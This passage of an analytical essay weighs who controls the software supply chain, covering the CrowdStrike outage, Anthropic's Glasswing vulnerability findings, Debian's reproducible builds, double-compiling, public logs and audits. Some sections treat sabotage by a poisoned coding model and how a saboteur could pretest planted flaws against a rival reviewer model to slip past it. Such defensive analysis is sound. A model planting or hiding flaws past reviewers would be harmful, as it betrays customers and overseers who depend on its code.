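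The CrowdStrike outage also bears on the claim that a big supplier gives customers someone to hold responsible. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate that Fortune 500 companies lost about $5.4 billion, of which insurers would cover a small part. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer put CrowdStrike's liability to Delta at less than $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024). In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025).

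Customers therefore had someone to sue, but paid for most of the damage themselves, at least at first. Even so, CrowdStrike published a detailed analysis within three weeks and hired two outside firms to review its code, which Lasse Collin could not have paid for.

CrowdStrike has since begun sending new rules to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Customers can also choose when to receive new rules. If the first group had been 1% of the machines, the faulty rules would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Sending updates in stages gives a single supplier much of the safety of ten suppliers, as long as the failure is quick and obvious. The SolarWinds backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks, so it would probably have passed every stage.

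### Accident, attack and abuse

CrowdStrike's customers were harmed by an accident, but a break-in at the company or the company's misuse of its own position could also harm them. An arrangement that protects well against one of these risks may protect poorly against another.

| Arrangement | Accident | Outside attack | Abuse by the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier serves everyone | Rare if it is careful, but can hit everyone; staged updates help a lot | Well defended, and worth an enormous effort to attack | Little prevents it except the law and the fear of exposure |
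| Many parties, each able to do harm alone (a dependency tree) | Frequent, mostly small | Weak, because the attacker can choose the easiest target | One dishonest party is enough, though most have limited reach |
| Several suppliers, each with its own customers | Limited to one supplier's customers | Limited in the same way | Customers can leave, if they notice and can afford it |
| Several parties that must agree | Catches bad releases, but can delay good ones | Strong, if the parties don't share flaws | Strongest, since an abuser needs accomplices |

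The strongest argument for concentrated control is that it helps defend against outside attacks. A company can pay people to monitor its systems at night, and one operator can act for all users at once, as GitHub did when it blocked the Shai-Hulud worm's uploads. But concentration also makes a successful attack more valuable. An attacker willing to spend two years befriending one volunteer would presumably put more effort into compromising a channel that reaches 8.5 million machines, and paid staff did not prevent the SolarWinds breach.

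The best argument for distributed control is that it protects against abuse, because there is no single party to coerce, bribe or corrupt. This works when a release needs several people's approval, or when customers can switch to another supplier. People often wrongly apply the argument to dependency trees, where an attacker can choose among hundreds of maintainers and needs to bribe only one.

The ability to leave also helps before anyone uses it, because a supplier that could lose its customers has a reason not to abuse them. This works well for coding tools, which developers can replace in an afternoon, but poorly for registries. It also doesn't help when nobody notices the abuse or when the alternatives answer to the same government. For example, an Iranian developer whom GitHub cut off in 2019 would have gained little from having more American code hosts to choose from.

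### Project Glasswing

AI companies now offer a new kind of concentrated defense by finding flaws in software they neither wrote nor sell. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company was also using the model to search open-source projects for flaws.

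Anthropic chose 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that they had to meet its security requirements, and that for most partners a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people.

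These are sensible criteria, but they favor companies that are already large. Several of the partners also control other steps of the supply chain. A small company that competes with one of them has to find flaws in its own software with a weaker model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the aim as giving the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage". This is meant to help them against attackers, but it partly helps them against competitors too.

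Anthropic does not fully control access either. Later in 2026, the US government ordered the company to suspend all access to the newer Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for some US organizations once the government approved. A defense that depends on one company's model can therefore stop working for all its users on the same day.

The partners have found a great deal, more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Open-source projects have been much slower. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

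| Open-source flaws that Anthropic reported | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count, with only 217 flaws fixed against 4,866 reported to maintainers, based on numbers from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 counts only the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 counts every flaw for which a fix has appeared since it was reported. The 12% figure is therefore fairer, though still low. Neither count includes flaws that partners fixed in their own products.

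Mozilla differs from the volunteers mostly in staffing. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 that he has published, of which he rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and was still assessing nine. Anthropic puts the accuracy of its findings at 94.2%, based only on the roughly 17% that outside security firms checked.

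So when one company finds many bugs, it can make work harder for the many maintainers who fix them. Other companies have tried doing more of the work before they contact anyone. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Red Hat, a subsidiary of IBM, also supplies fixes. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Red Hat has opened its clearinghouse to all customers. Supplying fixes relieves volunteers, but customers who get their fixes from Red Hat come to depend on it.

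### Knowing first

Anthropic's ledger contained 7,349 of its 37,966 findings in November. Most of the other 30,600 or so are unchecked, and many will turn out to be wrong or trivial. But even if half are false, Anthropic has a private list of about 15,000 real flaws in other people's software.

Such a list gives its holder some power without any access to the software's supply chain. The holder can decide whom to warn first and in what order its staff check the flaws. A dishonest holder could sell the list or use it to break into a competitor. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done anything like this, and its explanation for the delays, that it has too few people to check the findings, is believable.

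Anthropic has set two limits on itself. Its policy is normally to make flaws public after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix. According to its *About this dashboard*, it also publishes a fingerprint of each finding in the ledger and reveals the details later. Anyone can then check that the details match, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite an entry. But the ledger gives no sign of findings that Anthropic left out.

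Governments would also like to have such a list. The US National Security Agency, which had far more experience keeping secrets than an AI company does, hid a Windows flaw for years so it could use it for spying. Thieves published the agency's attack tool in 2017, and within weeks criminals had built it into WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many machines did not have it.

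Early knowledge of flaws does not stay exclusive for long. AISLE, an AI security firm, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a major cryptography library, well before Anthropic reported it. Between September and November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that others were finding the same flaws first. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Wider access to such models weakens the power that early knowledge gives any one company over the rest of the industry, but also makes waiting more dangerous, because attackers will be able to find the same flaws.

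Giving more organizations the model would speed up the search for flaws, but it would also create more places from which information about them could leak. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 partners had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, at least one would leak in 87% of years. Such a leak would normally expose flaws in one company's products. A leak at Anthropic would be much rarer but could expose thousands of unfixed flaws in hundreds of projects at once.

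## What would stop one party from controlling the chain?

Giving more people a model like Mythos helps them find accidental flaws, but it does much less to stop a registry, build service or model maker from misusing its position. Limiting that misuse requires outside checks or a way for users to leave. Volunteer-run Debian has the most advanced working example of an outside check.

### Rebuilding what Debian ships

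Debian's build servers turn source code into the files that users install, so an intruder there could insert malicious code during the build, as Sunspot did at SolarWinds. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. If the build server added something, an uncompromised second machine will produce a different file.

In the conference talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) presents a service that uses Debian's record of each build to recreate the same environment, builds the package again and compares the result with what Debian distributes. Most mismatches are innocent, because programs often write the time of the build, or the folder it ran in, into the finished file. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs that volunteers have fixed in 12 years.

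| Debian version, May 2026 | Packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs that match | Packages for any machine that match |
|---|---|---|
| forky, the next release | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| trixie, the current release | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The low figures for security updates come from a small sample (15 failing sources for PCs), but these are the updates people install in the greatest hurry. Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, lists 95.4% of forky's packages as passing a separate test that deliberately changes the build environment.

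Gevers (2026) announced in May, in *bits from the release team*, that Debian no longer lets new packages into its next release if nobody can reproduce them, or existing packages if they stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible may stay for now. Levsen called making every package reproducible "a political decision and nothing technical".

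Levsen asked the audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in one person's rebuilder. Debian has five or six rebuilders. In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, kpcyrd (2025) introduced a tool that lets users choose which rebuilders to trust and how many of them must agree before a package can be installed. With five rebuilders and a threshold of three, an attacker would have to control Debian's build server and three of the rebuilders, and two rebuilders could be offline without blocking installation. *repro-threshold 0.1.0* (docs.rs) explains that the user still has to assume that no group large enough to reach the threshold is colluding. Debian already packages the tool, although kpcyrd calls it experimental.

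Checking packages by rebuilding them has two gaps. Levsen's slides show a computer on which 60 of 2,268 packages did not match, and a user has to let such packages through unconfirmed. An attacker would choose one of those 60. kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel as an example of a package that could not be reproduced. The rebuilders also run the same program, so a bug in it could fool all of them.

Other projects are further behind:

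- **openSUSE**, another Linux distribution, added a reproducibility check to its build service, as Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in April.
- **PyPI** has no agreed method. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, thinks one could work without any effort from the people who publish packages. In its July report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of 12,180 popular releases in which two automatic tools reproduced only 15.4% and 19.1% exactly. If harmless differences are ignored, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from matching source count as equivalent, but then somebody has to define "harmless", and an attacker could exploit the definition.
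- **F-Droid**, a store for open-source Android apps, rebuilds every app it can. The same July report covers an attempt to repeat 18,904 of those successes, some of them years old. About 83% still built, and 94% of those were identical, so roughly 78% of the original confirmations could be repeated.
- **Signal**, the messaging app, had reproducible builds until Google's Play Store broke them, according to Reproducible Builds (2025).

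The strongest objection to reproducible builds is that they only show that a file matches its source. In the xz attack, the release archive was itself malicious. The July report also describes VCAligner, which matches a published package to the exact point in the project's history it came from. Across 2,984 Python packages, it cut the number of code changes an auditor would have to review from over 10.3 million to under 65,000. That would make an xz-style archive much easier to spot, but it would not have helped with keyv, where the attacker put the malicious code in the public repository.

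### Compiling the compiler twice

Debian's rebuilders all use the compiler named in the build record. If that compiler contained the hidden rules from Thompson's lecture, every rebuilder would produce the same backdoored file, and comparing their results would not reveal the backdoor. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* presents a test for this. The test requires the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and T, an unrelated compiler for the same language.

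1. Compile S with A. The result should be an exact copy of A. If it isn't, the build is not reproducible and the test can't go on. A poisoned compiler passes this step, because it copies its own rules.
2. Compile S with T and call the result B. B's bytes will differ from A's, since T translates code in its own way, but B should behave exactly as S says.
3. Compile S again, this time with B, and call the result C.
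4. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

If A is honest, A and B are two translations of the same source code, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Step 1 showed that A turns S into A, so B must also turn S into A, and C is identical to A.

If A is poisoned, it contains rules that do not appear in S. T doesn't contain those rules either, so B won't have them and can't put them into C, and C will differ from A.

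The attacker can avoid detection only by also poisoning T in a matching way. This is hard because the tester chooses T and can do so after the attack. T can also be slow or produce slow programs, since it only has to compile S once.

Wheeler proved formally that the method works and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which compiles much of the software on Linux systems, and a small compiler that Wheeler had deliberately compromised. Wheeler knows of only one public use since then on somebody else's software, the small compiler GNU Mes. Its developers got identical results on three Linux distributions, but they used three versions of GCC, so a backdoor shared by all three could have gone undetected. They later got the same result with an unrelated compiler, though Wheeler found the details sketchy.

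A compiler can pass the test and still be harmful. In 2016, programmers discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 was inserting calls into the programs it compiled to collect usage data. Wheeler says the test would not typically catch such calls. The test also needs a second compiler, which a young programming language may not have, and Wheeler worries that copyright and patent claims could stop people from writing one.

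*Trusting trust*, by the defense company Helsing, describes another approach. Helsing started from a 256-byte program that only turns typed digits into bytes and is short enough for a person to read in full. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on up to GCC. Helsing reviewed the 256 bytes with 121 separate checks and found nothing hidden. It admits that it still has to trust the operating system on which it ran the audit, and that an inherited compiler built the package manager that runs the whole process.

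### Public logs

A registry could send a doctored file to one hospital and the ordinary one to everybody else. The rebuilders would see only the ordinary file and report no problem.

A public log makes this much harder. The log is a list of file fingerprints that anyone can read and that only grows. The hospital's installer refuses any file that isn't in the log, so the attacker has to list the doctored file, and anyone can then see two fingerprints for the same version. The log's operator might try to show the hospital a different list, so the operator has to sign a short summary of the entire list, and outsiders compare the summaries they receive. Checking a file takes little data, because the fingerprints are combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, up to a single one at the top. Proving that a file is among a billion entries takes about 30 fingerprints, or roughly a kilobyte.

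The installer for the Go language has checked downloads against a log like this since 2019, but Google runs both the log and the default download service. Levsen lists a log of rebuilders' results as future work for Debian.

A log doesn't stop an attack on everybody, because the malicious release can look like any other entry, as the poisoned xz release would have. A log also helps only if somebody is watching it. Logs publish names too, so companies usually keep their private packages out of them.

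Users of a hosted code-writing model have no file to look up. Apple has dealt with a similar problem for the servers that run some of its AI features by publishing fingerprints of their software. Its devices send data only to servers that can prove they run a listed version. No leading supplier of coding agents seems to offer such a check.

### Review by a rival's model

The double-compiling test doesn't work on a model either, since two uncompromised models will write different programs for the same request. The nearest substitute is to have a competitor's model check the code.

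How well this works depends on whether different models miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The overlap was substantial, and it was greater for more accurate models, which is a problem for a method that would use the best ones. Coding errors may overlap less. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs from seven models and found that the kinds of error varied strongly from model to model, though even the largest often made simple mistakes. But these programs failed to compile or crashed, which a developer would notice without a reviewer. Song's small experiment, in which a mixed pair of models found more errors than a matched pair, is more relevant.

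Suppose a rival's model reviews the code and catches 60% of planted flaws. A saboteur who plants one flaw in one hospital's software has a 40% chance of success. If the reviewer's misses are independent, a saboteur who plants 20 flaws has about a 1 in 90 million chance of getting them all through. Rival review should therefore deter mass sabotage much better than a single targeted attack, provided someone notices a pattern in the flaws it catches.

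The best objection to rival review is that the saboteur can rent the rival's model too. They can test flaws on it privately and use only the ones it misses, which would push the 40% toward 100%. A customer can make this harder by keeping the choice of reviewing model secret. Rival review also means paying for a second model, and it sends the source code to a second company unless the reviewer is an open-weight model on the customer's own machines.

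Review by a model also takes people's time. Since October 2026, a model has read every upload to Debian's queue for new packages before a person does. In the first weeks, uploaders withdrew about a hundred uploads after its reviews, roughly a quarter of them over points the model had rated minor.

### Recording which model wrote what

If a model turned out to be poisoned, its customers would want to know which of their code it had written. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, nobody can tell. A provenance record for AI-written code would list the model's name and version, the date and perhaps the instructions for each change. A company could then search for everything a particular version wrote between March and May and check that code first.

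SLSA's build provenance does not record who or what wrote the code. The signatures that coding agents leave on commits are optional, and they are lost when someone copies a function into another project. Signed records from the model's maker would be harder to fake, but the maker is the party under suspicion. Such records would only help with cleanup after a compromise. They would also show which companies use which models, so they would need protection.

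### Charters and appeals

Stopping a registry from locking out a maintainer takes rules that bind its operator, because rebuilders and logs can't prevent a lockout. Unlike Ruby Central, the Python Software Foundation has an elected board. The Python community has also created a separate council for packaging, and Cannon was a nominee for it.

After the RubyGems dispute, Ruby Central concluded that people whose access changes should always learn what changed, why, whether it is permanent and whom they can ask. Its report also suggests that services such as GitHub show the effect of a permission change before anyone confirms it, which might have prevented Ruby Central from removing David Rodríguez by accident. The report adds that commit access had been the way into paid work, so existing maintainers could see every newcomer as a rival for income.

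These are good rules, but they don't allow an appeal to anyone outside Ruby Central. Debian has something like one. Under its constitution, which dates from 1998, developers elect a leader each year and can overturn decisions by the leader or a team in a general vote.

The strongest objection to such procedures is that they are slow, and GitHub had to block the Shai-Hulud worm at once. A charter can let the operator act first, then require it to give written reasons within a day or so and let outsiders review the decision. Those reviews also need people to do them, and the committee that oversees Ruby Central's open-source budget shrank from three members in mid-2025 to one by March 2026. A company that employs many people in a small community could also win its elections, so it is probably worth capping seats per employer, as Ruby Central's new bylaws do.

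### Public and pooled money

Sidekiq's withdrawn pledge was worth about 18% of Ruby Central's planned budget for 2025. If no sponsor paid for more than 5%, losing one would hardly threaten the organization. Paying maintainers also makes it less likely that a tired one will hand a project to an attacker like Jia Tan.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is the best-known public body that pays software maintainers. It began as a fund in 2022 and contracts maintainers for agreed work instead of giving them donations. It has spent tens of millions of euros, which is very little for a government but a lot for the projects it funds.

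A government that funds open-source infrastructure could become a sponsor that nobody dares to upset. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation turned down a $1.5 million US government grant, meant largely for PyPI's security, because its terms would have barred the foundation from running diversity programs, even with other money. A few months later Anthropic promised the foundation the same amount over two years. PyPI is probably safer as a result, but a company that makes AI models is now among its larger donors. A shared fund in which no contributor chooses the projects would be better than relying on a single government or company. However, each contributor would get less credit for its money and so have less reason to join.

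### Being able to leave

Users can credibly threaten to leave a supplier if they have a mirror, a fork or a file format that works elsewhere. Signatures help because, as Kalu and Davis point out, they stay with a file whoever runs the mirror. A mirror could still serve an old file with a valid signature and a known security hole, so it also needs a signed list of current versions.

Mirrors also copy poisoned releases unless they delay new versions, as gem.coop is testing. A mirror nobody has used may not work when people need it. An organization that depends on npm could check for this at little cost by blocking npm for a day each year and seeing which builds fail.

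The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, generally gives customers of cloud services a legal right to switch providers with at most two months' notice. From January 2027, providers may not charge them for switching, but a company would still have to rewrite its build workflows for the new host.

### Contracts

Windsurf had less than five days to prepare when Anthropic cut its capacity. A contract could have required 90 days' notice. It could also name a model version and bar the supplier from changing that version or the standing instructions sent with each request. The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic came close to this.

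Anthropic and OpenAI already sell access to dated versions of their models and announce retirements in advance. These practices don't protect a customer who loses capacity while the model is still on sale, as happened to Windsurf.

The main objection to contracts is that they protect customers who already have bargaining power, and the repair shop's developer can't negotiate any of this. A government order will usually override a contract, and damages may be capped far below the loss, as Delta found with CrowdStrike. Customers also can't easily check that a hosted version has stayed the same. A customer who freezes a model keeps its weaknesses and falls behind competitors.

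### Auditing the model makers

Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that an audit is of little use if the auditors can only question the model. Auditors would need to see the data used in post-training, the list of people who can change it, and a log of who has changed it. Requiring two people to approve each change would also help, and the rule would apply to executives and AI agents as much as to junior staff.

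Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind. Model makers do commission outside tests, mostly of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. They would object that training data is among their most valuable secrets and that each additional auditor could leak it or tamper with it. Both objections are fair, though banks have similar concerns and still let auditors in.

A harder problem is that small suppliers may not be able to afford an audit. If an audit costs $5 million, it would take 0.025% of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 25% from one that earns $20 million. Mandatory audits could therefore leave fewer suppliers, though each would be better inspected. Requiring audits only for models with many users would mostly avoid this, but makers of open-weight models often don't know how many users they have, and the leading makers are in China.

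### Competition law

Competition authorities can block a purchase or attach conditions to it. For uv, a sensible condition would be that its defaults don't favor OpenAI's services, or that a foundation owns the uv name.

Most purchases of software tools are too small to require notifying merger authorities. The EU's thresholds are generally based on turnover, and a startup that gives its software away has very little. The US threshold is based mainly on price and is around $130 million. The purchase of a tool as widely used as uv can fall below both.

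Large deals can also pass merger review. In 2018 the European Commission approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub without conditions, reasoning that Microsoft had no incentive to make GitHub less open to rival tools because developers would leave. Microsoft has largely kept GitHub open, as the Commission expected. But a merger review happens once, before anyone knows what the buyer will add. The Commission reviewed a code host, which then bought npm in 2020, expanded Actions and launched Copilot, and leaving GitHub is now much harder.

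Tougher rules would also have a downside. Investors funded Astral's free tools partly because they hoped to sell the company, and if such sales became difficult, some tools like these would never be built.

### What remains open

Steering is hard to limit because a default is rarely illegal and usually looks helpful. People can use rival models to check whether an agent always picks its owner's database, but those models also have owners with interests of their own. Public tests like Amplifying's might do more if someone with no product to sell ran them every month.

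The simplest way for companies to limit surveillance is to run more of the chain themselves. A company that downloads packages through its own cache reveals to the registry only that someone there wanted them, and one that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't send its code to anyone, though small firms will rarely bother with either.

| Measure | Cut off | Alter | Steer | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
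| Independent rebuilders | A little, since others can build too | Stops a dishonest build server | No | No |
| Diverse double-compiling | No | Exposes a poisoned compiler | No | No |
| Public logs | No | Exposes special copies for one target | No | No, and they publish names |
| Rival model's review | No | Catches some sabotage by a model's maker | A little | Worse, unless it runs locally |
| Provenance of AI-written code | No | Speeds up the cleanup | Makes patterns visible | Slightly worse |
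| Charters and appeals | Limits arbitrary lockouts | Limits administrators acting alone | A little | Can restrict access to logs |
| Pooled funding | Weakens any one payer's threat | Fewer exhausted maintainers | No | Less need to sell usage data |
| Mirrors, forks, portable formats | The best protection, mostly for existing versions | No | Lets users leave | A private cache helps |
| Contracts | Gives notice, to customers who can bargain | Fixes the model version | A little | Can forbid keeping code, but is hard to check |
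| Audits of model makers | No | Limits insiders and executives | Could find paid preferences | Could check what the maker keeps |
| Competition law | Can forbid refusing rivals | No | The strongest tool, but slow | No |
| **Left uncovered** | Government orders; new versions after a cut-off | Malicious code in the public source; a single well-hidden flaw from a model | Defaults that nobody notices | Hosted agents that receive the whole codebase |
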